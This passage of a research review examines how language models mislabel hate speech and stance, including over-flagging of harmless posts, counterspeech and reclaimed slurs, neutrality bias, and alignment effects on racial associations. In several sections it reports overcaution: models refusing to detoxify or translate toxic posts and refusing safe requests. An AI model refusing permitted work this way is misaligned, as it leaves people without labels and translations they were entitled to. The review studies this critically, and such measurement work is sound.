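This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Recall exceeds precision exactly when a model flags more posts than are actually hateful, which happens more easily when hate is rare. Part of the difference between datasets could therefore come from the share of hateful posts in each. For the same reason, the gaps alone don't show whether a model has a low threshold for flagging posts or is bad at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. The researchers also didn't add or remove a sensitive topic while keeping the rest of a text the same.

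Models also produced many false alarms on ToxiGen in Hu's test, where Mistral-7B flagged 61% of the harmless statements and Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94%. Both flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Hu's test used different models and asked a broader question (whether the content was unsafe), but it shows that over-flagging can occur even on a dataset without sensitive topics.

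Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidence could help find its errors. They compared the model's stated confidence, the agreement among its repeated answers, and the probability it assigned to the answer token. Each measure stayed within a narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard. Token probability worked best, but on Latent Hatred it ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one only 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discarding low-confidence labels would therefore leave many false alarms in the data.

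Mentioning a group can cause false alarms even in systems that were not trained to refuse. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome". *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that training-data filters and guardrails, the models that check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, both over-flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. People would have kept 91.3% of the content that guardrails flagged, although this figure also depends on how rare harmful content was in the sample.

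Current models do much better on simple sentences. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test sentences. It contains 421 templates that each appear with seven groups, changing only the group's name. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 95% and 97% for all four models.

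The differences between groups in false positives mostly disappeared within identical templates. The differences in the full collection came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Comparing groups this way can't detect a tendency to flag text about every named group equally, but accuracy was high, so any such tendency is probably small.

Some of the remaining false alarms occurred because the models applied a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's. All four models made the same error 9.5 times as often as they would have by chance, especially on abuse of individuals, which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech unless it targets a protected group.

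### Quoted hate

Counterspeech challenges hateful or false claims and often has to repeat them. For example, someone might reply to a post saying that Jews are born greedy by explaining that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes. The reply mentions the hateful words rather than using them, but a labeller that reacts to the words themselves may remove it along with the original post.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on hateful statements paired with replies written by experts, and on false claims about subjects such as vaccines paired with rebuttals. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the original averaged 3.44 words. The models first judged whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language, then whether it was hateful or misinformation.

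GPT-4 mistook 20% of the mentions of hate speech for uses of it. When asked directly about hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the counterspeech, compared with 11.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 20.0% for Perspective's toxicity score. The rate varied by group, from 12.2% for counterspeech about Jewish people to zero for counterspeech about disabled people. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the counterspeech in which it had confused mention with use, and 4.5% of the rest. This suggests that the confusion causes some of the false alarms, though a text that is hard to classify for another reason could lead to both errors.

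GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.6% of the anti-hate replies that contained quotation marks and 7.2% of those that didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Gligorić and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to quote the most severe language word for word.

GPT-4 raised far fewer false alarms when the prompt explained the distinction. The researchers gave it a definition, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, added examples and asked it to reason step by step. False alarms on counterspeech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while hits fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. On these figures, d′ rose from about 2.2 to 2.9, meaning GPT-4 got better at telling hate from counterspeech, and c rose from +0.3 to +0.7, meaning its threshold for flagging text also went up. If only the threshold had changed, cutting false alarms to 1.6% would have reduced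 hits to about 51%.

### Reclaimed slurs and cues about the speaker

People sometimes reclaim a slur for their own group by using it with affection or pride. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems built on language models, along with Perspective, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program could have matched that accuracy by always answering "reclaimed". Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

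WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one, so its d′ on these posts was close to zero. In Hu's test, which used other material, the same model flagged 13% of harmless items and missed 11% of harmful ones. The comparison is a little unfair because WildGuard's developers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot rather than posts. But it shows that a false alarm rate means little unless we know what the harmless texts were.

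Chance and Chang also added a sentence to the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and its F1 score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang think the model lowered its scores in general rather than getting better at telling the two uses apart. That may be too pessimistic, since scores for reclaimed uses fell about twice as far, but the change made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

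Whether a slur is reclaimed depends partly on who is speaking, so a classifier can reasonably give some weight to the speaker's identity. This is harder to justify when the post contains no slur. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) added cues about the speaker's ethnicity to 3,000 posts, 600 of them hateful, and counted how often four models changed their labels. An explicit cue was a phrase such as "The Indian person said" before the post. For an implicit cue, Llama-3-8B rewrote the post in British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican or African-American English.

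| Model | Labels changed by an explicit cue | Labels changed by dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12–24% | 12–15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3–4% | 9–13% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10–13% | 20–23% |
| GPT-4-turbo | about 2% | 8–11% |

A changed label isn't always a false alarm, and the paper is inconsistent about which way labels usually change. Its introduction reports more changes among posts first labelled harmless, but according to its results, most models changed labels from hateful to harmless. Among posts first labelled harmless, African-American and Jamaican cues were more likely than others to change the label to "hateful".

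The cues also changed more than who appeared to be speaking. Adding "The Indian person said" turns a post into a quotation, so a model might reasonably stop calling it hateful. Some dialect rewrites changed the meaning. One turned a wish to shoot children into a wish to give them a "good ol' fashioned British bashing". Llama-3-8B refused to produce another 372 of the 15,000 rewrites, and if its refusals stayed in the test, calling them harmless was correct. The study is good evidence that labels are unstable, but weaker evidence that a speaker's ethnicity causes over-flagging.

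### Commercial systems on the same posts

A platform's choice of moderation service affects which harmless posts it removes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The services too often flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed implicit hate speech. OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the others, but each service made both kinds of error. Adjusting the threshold for flagging would not be enough, because a higher threshold would spare more counterspeech but let through even more implicit hate.

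In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on 1.3 million sentences, built by inserting the names of 125 groups into templates. The systems were Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four chat models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The researchers put each system's hate scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02. Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged around 0.1, probably for different reasons. Mistral's service also gave the hateful sentences the highest average of any system (0.943), which suggests that it tends to flag text more readily in general. Perspective gave the hateful sentences the lowest average (0.514), so it separated the two kinds of sentence less well. These are average scores rather than error rates,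 so they can't be used to calculate d′ or c.

The systems disagreed partly about what counts as harmless. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored positive sentences containing slurs against Black people at 0.855 or higher, and OpenAI's service scored them at 0.142 or lower. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate, so by their standard Claude was right to flag them.

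Fasching and Lelkes also estimated how high a system's own score had to be before it answered "hate speech". The threshold was 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.629 for Mistral's, whichever group the sentence named. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, it varied by group and was close to zero for some slurs. They call this threshold a decision boundary. It is a different measure from c because it comes from comparing two outputs of the same system, without checking either against a correct answer.

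*Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) reports full counts for three chat models on 5,080 YouTube comments, 1,334 of them harmful. The prompt asked whether a comment contained cyberbullying, harassment or harmful language, without defining these terms. GPT-4.1 flagged 143 harmless comments, Gemini 1.5 Pro 354 and Claude 3 Opus 83. The counts give a d′ of 2.8 for GPT-4.1, 2.5 for Gemini and 2.6 for Claude, and a c of +0.4, +0.1 and +0.7, respectively. Gemini and Claude were thus about equally good at telling harmful comments from harmless ones, and differed mainly in their thresholds. Gemini caught 206 more harmful comments than Claude and flagged 271 more harmless ones.

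GPT-4.1 and Gemini often flagged comments about mental health, even supportive ones such as "please take care of yourself". Claude's false alarms more often involved sarcasm. All three models wrongly flagged the same comment only 12 times, so most false alarms were particular to one model. But if their errors had been unrelated, fewer than one shared false alarm would be expected.

### Whether safety alignment moved the threshold

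Hu, Muminovic, and Gligorić et al. all report both hits and false alarms, so d′ and c can be calculated for their models. None of these studies shows that safety alignment lowered a threshold, because they compare finished models that differ in size, data and every stage of training. All five of Hu's ranked models were instruction-tuned, yet their c values ranged from −1.2 to +0.7.

In the closest comparison within one model family, however, the chat version flagged text less readily than the version without RLHF. GPT-3.5-instruct, which Gligorić and colleagues describe as having no RLHF, flagged 86.7% of the hateful statements and 25.6% of the counterspeech. Its d′ (how well it told the two apart) was 1.8, and its c (its bias against flagging) was −0.2. GPT-3.5-turbo, the chat version, had a d′ of 2.0 and a c of +0.2. The margins of error on the two models' false alarm rates (the share of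 counterspeech flagged) overlap slightly, and the versions may differ in other ways too.

The same paper suggests that safety features against health misinformation make models flag rebuttals containing words such as "mRNA" and "vaccine". Safety alignment may contribute, but the error also occurs without it. A much older kind of classifier, trained to detect fake news, wrongly flagged 97.9% of the rebuttals. GPT-3.5-instruct wrongly flagged more of them than GPT-3.5-turbo did (26.1% against 22.1%).

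Later training can change both the false alarm rate and d′. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on the outputs of a reasoning model. In Hu's test, its false alarm rate was 16.5% and its d′ was 1.8, compared with 84.8% and 0.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also reasoned before answering, which Llama-3.1-8B did not, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training alone.

A system prompt can also move a model's threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how well 13 models refused unsafe requests while answering safe ones. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. The threshold for refusing, c, averaged 0.30 with a system prompt that emphasised refusal and 0.55 with one that emphasised answering, and every model moved in the same direction.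 The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′, which measures how well a model separates unsafe requests from safe ones. The experiment tested refusals rather than labels, but a moderation service adds its own instructions, so a low threshold in a finished product may come from its prompt.

Differences in prompt format can also make it hard to compare a base model with its tuned version. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured d′ and c in both kinds of model on a different task, detecting AI-written text. It gave the base models plain text and the tuned models a chat, so it marks comparisons between them as confounded.

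## When stereotypes are missed and strong views are labelled neutral

A labeller can also make the opposite error and call a partisan or stereotyped text neutral. One possible cause is even-handedness training, since a model trained not to take sides in its own answers may also be less likely to report that someone else has. Another possible cause is that the model doesn't detect that a text is about a social group, so it doesn't check for a stereotype.

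Much of the direct evidence comes from stance detection, the task of labelling a text as for, against or neutral towards a target. A model that avoids strong judgements can label strong views as neutral, which makes the error easy to see. In hate speech detection, such a model can only answer "not hateful", and the error looks like any other missed post.

### Weibo posts about the war in Ukraine

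Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, investigated whether safety training affects the labels that models give. Their material came from their earlier study, *The Russia–Ukraine War in Chinese Social Media* (2024), for which they had collected over 14,000 posts from February 2022 to July 2023 on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. They told GPT-3.5 to act as a narratologist, summarise the narratives in English and label each one pro-Russian, pro-Ukraine or neutral. The prompt explained some coded language, such as "UkNazi" for Ukrainian soldiers, a sign of a pro-Russian post, and "Veggie Goose" for the Russian army, a sign of a pro-Ukraine one. It defined neutral narratives as factual updates that describe the fighting without assigning blame.

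Rogers and Zhang then went through the labels with subject experts and corrected those they thought wrong. Most corrections changed "neutral" to "pro-Russian". GPT-3.5 had labelled as neutral most of the posts that the experts thought took a side. Going by GPT-3.5's labels, Weibo users discussed the war fairly neutrally, which matches the Chinese government's official position. The corrected labels instead indicated that official accounts and influencers were spreading Russian propaganda on a large scale.

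Rogers and Zhang gave the same posts and prompt to four open models to test whether safety training was responsible. Leidinger and Rogers had already ranked these models by their responses to unfinished questions that invite a stereotype, such as "why are older men", covering more than 170 social groups. Llama-2, from Meta, refused most often, fully or partly. Mistral-7B, from France, also refused most of the potentially harmful prompts. Qwen-1.5, from China, refused fewer than half. Falcon-7b, from the United Arab Emirates, refused far less often than the others, and often completed the stereotype and then added a disclaimer.

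All four models labelled most of the Weibo posts neutral. Llama-2 did so most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, though the differences were small. The models ranked in the same order for refusals, where the differences were large. The table shows how the models labelled five posts that the experts had changed from neutral to pro-Russian.

| Post | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen-1.5 | Falcon |
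|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian forces capture a Ukrainian who insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother | Neutral | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Ukraine |
| A British man leaves his family for a Ukrainian refugee | Neutral | Pro-Ukraine | Neutral | Pro-Ukraine |
| Sanctions don't work and they harm civilians | Pro-Russia | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Most Russians trust Putin | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia |
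| Hungary refuses to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy | Neutral | Pro-Russia | Neutral | Neutral |

Five difficult posts are too few to test the ranking, but they show that the models erred in different ways. Falcon, which had the weakest guardrails, agreed with the experts on only one post and labelled two of the posts pro-Ukraine. Llama-2 wrongly stated in its summary of the first post that Russian forces had captured the mother. This comprehension error may have had nothing to do with safety training.

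### How much the matching order proves

Rogers and Zhang conclude that models with stronger bias mitigation give more neutral labels. If the two were unrelated, the four models would rank in the same order on both by chance one time in 24. The match is suggestive only if the order is stable, and the gaps are so small that another sample of posts might reverse it. The models also differ in their makers, their training data and probably how well they handle Chinese.

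The small gaps between the models are a bigger problem for the conclusion. If safety training caused most of the neutral labels, Falcon should have found far more pro-Russian posts than Llama-2 did. Since all four models labelled similar shares of posts neutral, the main cause is probably something they had in common.

The prompt is one possible explanation. It instructed GPT-3.5 to treat factual updates as neutral, and the post about Hungary reports a fact, so "neutral" is a defensible label. The experts, unlike GPT-3.5, knew which accounts were spreading such news and why. They had also seen GPT-3.5's labels before making their own, which could have swayed them either way. Labels from experts who hadn't seen GPT-3.5's answers would have been a fairer standard.

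Another possible explanation for the neutral labels is the Chinese text that the models learned from. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* explains that a model trained on state-censored text may be less likely to reflect prohibited views. Such a model might treat the government's usual way of describing the war as ordinary reporting and label it neutral, even without any safety training, though this is speculative.

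Even a firm result about how models classify stance would be weak evidence about how they classify hate speech, because a post can support Russia without attacking anyone, and a model that misses a political slant might still recognise a slur.

### Tweets about abortion

Three instruction-tuned models also missed strong views when Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had them label 280 tweets by the writer's stance on abortion. According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against, 16.4% were in favour and 16.1% expressed no position. Zephyr-7B labelled only 27.9% "against", while Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each labelled 43.9%. Even if all of those labels were correct, Zephyr would have missed 111 of the 189 opposed tweets, and the other two models would have missed 66 each.

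Kotte calls this neutrality bias because the models moved tweets from "against" to "none". But ordinary inaccuracy could produce much of the same pattern. A labeller that classified 60% of the tweets in each class correctly and split its errors evenly between the other two labels would label 47% of the tweets "against" and 26% "none", even with no bias towards neutrality. This is because two thirds of the tweets belong in "against", so most errors move tweets out of that class.

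The results for Mistral and Qwen are close to this example. Zephyr's are harder to explain by inaccuracy alone, since random labelling would have put 33% of the tweets in "against". A model with a true preference for neutrality would also mislabel tweets as "none" rather than "favor", and Kotte reports errors in that direction.

Kotte then changed the instructions but kept the same models. One version described the model as "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm". This lowered the share labelled "against" from 43.9% to 37.1% for Mistral and from 27.9% to 25.0% for Zephyr, but raised it from 43.9% to 46.1% for Qwen. Another version described the model as a text-classification function and did not mention safety. This lowered Mistral's share almost as much, to 38.2%, so the safety wording may not have caused the drop.

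The three models erred in different directions on offensive language and hate speech, and a single model can be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of +1.2. Mistral and Qwen both had a d′ of about 1.5, with a c of +0.2 and +0.1 respectively. Zephyr was only slightly worse at telling offensive tweets from harmless ones, but it needed much more evidence before it flagged a tweet. On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen wrongly marked 60.4% and 53.3% of the harmless tweets as hateful.

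Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the tweets in the sample were hateful, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and flagged 68 of the 285 harmless ones, which a researcher who checked only the total would not have noticed.

Kotte does not claim that alignment caused any of these patterns, because the three models differ in base model, data and tuning. They are also small, and larger models can label stance well when a text states its view clearly. *IssueBench (2025)* compared 13 models at labelling the stance of chatbot answers on contested issues and chose Llama-3.1-70B, which almost never confused "pro" with "con". However, a model that avoids this mistake could still label some pro and con answers neutral.

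In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used Gemma-3-27B to label models' responses to politicians' posts as support, opposition, neutral or uncertain. Human checkers found 31 of 35 labels correct for direct replies and 28 of 35 for comments on quoted posts. These samples are small, and people on social media often express themselves less plainly than chatbots do.

### When a model doesn't register race

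The best evidence that alignment can make a model overlook a social group comes from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. Both versions share the same pretraining. The study used 9,232 prompts to test whether the models linked the word "black" with weapons, guilt and unpleasantness.

An implicit prompt gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to write "black" or "white" next to each, using each colour once. An unbiased model would put "black" next to the negative word half the time. An explicit prompt stated the association and asked whether the model agreed. An unbiased model would never agree.

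Alignment cut agreement with the explicit statements from 49.6% to 8.1%, but it raised the share of answers linking "black" with the negative word on the implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%. That share was 93.6% when the prompt told the aligned model to treat black and white purely as colours, and 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words. The aligned model seemed to treat "black" and "white" as colours unless something else in the prompt pointed to race.

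One could object that the implicit test measures colour symbolism, since English links black with bad things for reasons that are not all racial. Sun, Mao and colleagues count an answer as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, even if the speaker meant no harm. On a narrower definition, the increase would be less alarming, but it would still suggest that the aligned model was less likely to connect the words with race.

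The researchers looked for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B, using a method called activation patching. They took the model's internal activity for "black" or "white" in an implicit prompt and inserted it into a question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or color. Their score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change for "race", so a positive score means the model represented the word more as a color than as a race.

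The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ordinary implicit prompts and 0.189 on those that specified colours. It scored −0.345 on prompts with names, so it could still represent race when the context was clear. The base model scored −0.022 on the ordinary prompts, close to an even balance.

Sun, Mao and colleagues suggest that representing race triggers the caution a model learned in alignment, and that otherwise associations from before alignment affect its answers. To test this, they made the aligned 8B model represent the words "black" and "white" as races. Inserting internal activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased answers on the implicit prompts from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as races reduced them to 42.4%. Changing only the first 20 of the model's 32 layers worked just as well (42.3%), but changing only the later layers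 worked less well (58.7%).

The training also reduced agreement with explicit stereotypes, but it left more responses without a clear answer. Their share rose from 0.7% to 16.8% when the researchers trained all the layers, and to 3.7% when they trained only the early layers. A labelling program would have to treat these responses as missing labels.

These experiments are good evidence that representing race affects the answers, but they don't fully explain the larger model's results. Before the extra training, the aligned 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, while the aligned 70B model agreed with 8.1%. The sharp contrast between explicit and implicit bias therefore appeared in the 70B model, but the experiments on its cause used the 8B model. The training examples also did more than clarify word meanings. One described employers treating Black and White staff unequally,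 so the model may have learned to talk about discrimination as well as to notice race.

*Aligned but Blind* measures a model's own associations, and none of its prompts involve judging a text. Its finding would apply to labelling only if an aligned model also overlooked race in whole posts, where the surrounding words usually make clear what "black" means. The model would have to do so even when instructed to look for hate or stereotypes, which should make it more likely to consider race, and the failure would have to change the label. Researchers could test this by having the base and aligned versions label the same ambiguous posts, then inserting the representation of race into the aligned version and checking whether it flags stereotypes it had missed.

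### Choosing a stereotype and recognising one

A labeller can only recognise a stereotype it has learned. A model that had never learned that some people consider women less qualified would have no basis for flagging the remark about lowering standards to hire more women. A model that has learned a stereotype holds it only if the stereotype also influences the model's own choices. A model that holds a stereotype can still identify it in somebody else's text.

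In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, caste and accent. In one decision task, two people from different groups arrive at a community feast, and only one may eat with the village elders. The model had to choose in one word. On average, the models refused 16.1% of the decision prompts. When they answered, they chose the stereotyped option 98% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 91%, and the other six were all above 99%.

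In this format, a model can do little to avoid bias except refuse or disobey the instruction, but random choices would have produced a rate of about 50%. The number of usable answers also ranged from 136 for GPT-OSS-120B to 1,361 for GPT-5.4-nano.

Kumar and colleagues argue that alignment suppresses stereotypes in tasks that look like bias tests and leaves them intact elsewhere. Their results show that the task matters, but some are the opposite of what this argument predicts. GPT-5.4-mini gave stereotyped answers to 100% of the decision prompts it answered and 57% of the sentence-completion prompts, even though the decision prompts are the more obvious test of bias. Four of the seven models also had higher average scores on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones.

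Some of the tasks also don't clearly separate holding a stereotype from knowing one. One told the models to match people to jobs "based on common societal perceptions", which amounts to asking for a stereotype. Another, a fill-in-the-blank task, asked which group most logically fits a description such as "pure and sacred". A model that picks Brahmins, the priestly caste in Hindu tradition, may be endorsing the caste hierarchy or only describing it. All seven models gave the stereotyped answer about 99% of the time on this task, so they clearly know the stereotypes that a labeller would need to recognise.

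The same paper includes a small, direct test of recognition. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether the models' longer answers contained stereotypes, and two of the authors checked 150 of its judgements. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's kappa with the human judges was 0.79 for stereotypes, compared with an overall 0.87 between the two humans. GPT-5.4-mini thus recognised stereotypes almost as consistently as people did, even though it had chosen the stereotyped option in all 1,227 of its own decision answers.

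These answers came from templates that named the group, so the stereotypes were probably easier to spot than those in sarcastic posts. Most models did badly on the subtler microaggressions that Dönmez and colleagues tested, though their study could not isolate the effect of alignment.

A model's own associations can still affect its labels. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) marked posts in existing stance datasets by dialect and writing complexity. They found that models wrongly associated African American dialect with opposition to Donald Trump, and simple writing with support for marijuana. These stereotypes led models to assign a view to a post's author, which is a different error from labelling a strong view neutral. The researchers trace such stereotypes to pretraining data, so the error doesn't require safety alignment.

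A model might also under-flag a stereotype it holds if it treats the stereotype as fact and so doesn't classify it as offensive. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model is more likely to miss the stereotypes that it chooses itself. If GPT-5.4-mini is typical, the link may be weak, at least for openly stated stereotypes.

The same distinction applies to political neutrality. Osman and colleagues asked models for their own stance on politicians' posts and found that instruction tuning made neutral answers more common. Their share rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma-3-12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. But a model can decline to take a side on abortion and still correctly label a tweet as opposing it.

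In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' survey answers with those of real people and found that the models leaned towards kinder, more socially approved answers. In three models, the lean was strongest when the model answered as itself, weaker when it played a person with a given background, and weakest, though still present, when it predicted which answer that person would choose. Labelling somebody else's post is closer to prediction than to giving an opinion, so a model's own caution probably affects its labels less than its opinions. Asking the model what the post's author thinks, and stating that its own view is irrelevant, might reduce the effect further.

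## How errors vary with the targeted group and the language

An average error rate can hide large differences between targeted groups and between languages. If a model refuses to classify posts about immigrants twice as often as posts about women, a researcher who drops the refusals will undercount hostility to immigrants. If a model misses more hate in Swahili than in English, a platform that relies on it will protect its Swahili-speaking users less. However, the most detailed figures on refusals by group come from detoxification, and many of the figures by language also come from tasks other than labelling.

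### Which posts models refuse to rewrite

Im and colleagues told nine models to detoxify English posts while preserving their meaning. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the collection of posts. Another model, Microsoft's Phi-4, identified the refusals, including partial ones, and agreed with the human consensus on 87% of a test sample of 200 replies.

Phi-4 also recorded which social categories each post touched on, such as religion or age, and could assign several to one post. The researchers then calculated a bias ratio for each category:

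R = (category's share of refusals) / (category's share of the data).

This ratio equals the category's refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate. If a model refuses 10% of posts overall, a ratio of 1.63 means it refuses about 16% of posts in that category, and a ratio of 0.81 means it refuses about 8%.

| Category | Average ratio | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 1.22–1.94 |
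| Religion | 1.49 | 1.15–1.81 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 | 1.11–1.52 |
| Ability | 0.99 | 0.95–1.01 |
| Body type | 0.96 | 0.89–1.05 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 0.73–0.90 |

All nine models refused disproportionately many posts about nationality, religion and political ideology, and disproportionately few about gender and sex. Results varied for sexual orientation, with ratios from 0.70 for Mixtral to 1.43 for GPT-4o mini, and for race, with ratios from 0.86 to 1.32. Switching models can therefore change which groups' posts are refused disproportionately often.

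The ratios don't show that naming a group triggers a refusal, because they don't adjust for how toxic the posts are. In most cases, the refused posts scored higher on an automatic toxicity measure than the average post in their collection. If posts that attack a nationality tend to be harsher than posts that attack women, that alone could produce the pattern. A better test changes only the group's name. Wang and Song's labelling experiment did this, and most of the differences in false positives disappeared.

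The ratios also may not predict labelling errors well, because a model that refuses to rewrite a post may still label it hateful. Researchers can use them to choose which groups to check first, but not to estimate how many labels will be missing.

### Detoxification in five other languages

Im and colleagues repeated the test with five of the models on French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean posts. The models refused Spanish posts most often (over 40% for Gemma 2 9B) and Chinese posts least often (as low as 0.44% for GPT-4o mini). Political ideology was the most overrepresented category among refusals in every language except German, where race and ethnicity was. Religion had the second-highest ratio in English but a low one in Chinese.

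Im and colleagues warn that the Chinese rate may be low because the models didn't notice the toxicity, since earlier work found that language models often fail to identify unsafe Chinese text. They also warn that the datasets differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language. For example, they cite a paper on moderating online games as the source of the Chinese posts, and insults between players may be easier to rewrite than hate speech from social media.

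They attribute both the high Spanish rate and the low Chinese rate to safety training centred on English. Such training might make a model oversensitive in one language and undersensitive in another, but the explanation needs a separate test because it can account for both high and low rates.

The proposed remedy provides a better comparison because it keeps the posts the same. Qwen-MT translated the English posts from HateXplain into Chinese, GPT-4o mini detoxified them, and the pipeline translated the results back into English. False refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%, or from roughly 1,400 to 130 in a collection of about 12,000 posts.

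Different datasets can't explain this drop, but the translation may have softened the posts or lost their slurs. Qwen-MT scored 22.55 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The final texts were also only moderately similar in meaning to the originals, though removing abuse inevitably changes the meaning somewhat. The published toxicity scores are for the posts that GPT-4o mini still refused, so they don't show whether the rewritten texts were still toxic.

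Translation is riskier for labelling than for rewriting. Losing a slur in translation does little harm when a rewriting system would have removed it anyway, but a labeller may need that slur to recognise the post as hateful. Im and colleagues caution that translation may affect the detection of unsafe content.

### Translating posts into English before labelling

Many languages have no good toxicity classifier, so platforms have a practical reason to translate posts into English. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared 27 pipelines, with and without this translation, on posts in 17 languages. It scored most pipelines by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

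One of the translators, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes refused to translate toxic posts. If a pipeline passes the refusal to the classifier in place of a translation, the classifier will probably label it harmless, and the pipeline will miss the toxic post.

The Meta researchers trained the same model further on translation examples, and its refusal rate fell in every language. Annotators then checked a sample of posts that the original version had apparently refused and found that the newly trained version had translated all of them.

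The check also showed that the program used to detect refusals was right about every sampled refusal in German and Thai, but only 40% of those in Levantine Arabic. A raw comparison of German and Arabic refusal rates would therefore be misleading.

Removing refusals didn't always improve the labels. With a fixed English classifier, the translation training raised AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with plenty of online text. It could lower accuracy in low-resource languages, which have little training text. The training may have made the model worse at translating languages that its examples covered poorly, though the study doesn't test this.

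Translation usually helped. In 13 of 16 languages, the best translation pipeline had a higher AUC than classifiers that had not been trained on the same collection. In Ukrainian, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.85.

Four of those 13 wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, mean little because both approaches had AUCs below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The posts in these languages came from the same collection as the Hindi posts, where both AUCs were also below 0.5. This pattern suggests a problem with the collection's labels, or a mismatch with what the classifiers detect, rather than separate weaknesses in five languages.

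The study also had Llama 3.1 8B label the posts itself. In six of the seven languages with the least online text, it was more accurate when it first translated the posts into English. Its labels without translation may therefore understate how well it can interpret the posts. But this evidence is weak, because the seven languages include all five from the doubtful collection.

### Toxicity labels on matched texts

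Comparing labels directly across languages requires texts that mean the same thing in each language. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025) nearly meets this requirement. Professional translators adapted about 1,000 English texts from Reddit into 27 other languages, replacing some American references with local ones. Annotators and ten models from 2024 or earlier then rated the texts for toxicity and seven more specific harms.

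All the models agreed less with the annotators in languages with fewer online resources. Agreement dropped by at most about 10% from the best-resourced group to the worst-resourced one. However, the worst-resourced group consisted mostly of languages such as Danish, Hebrew, Thai and Ukrainian. The drop could be larger for languages with far less online text, such as Zulu or Amharic.
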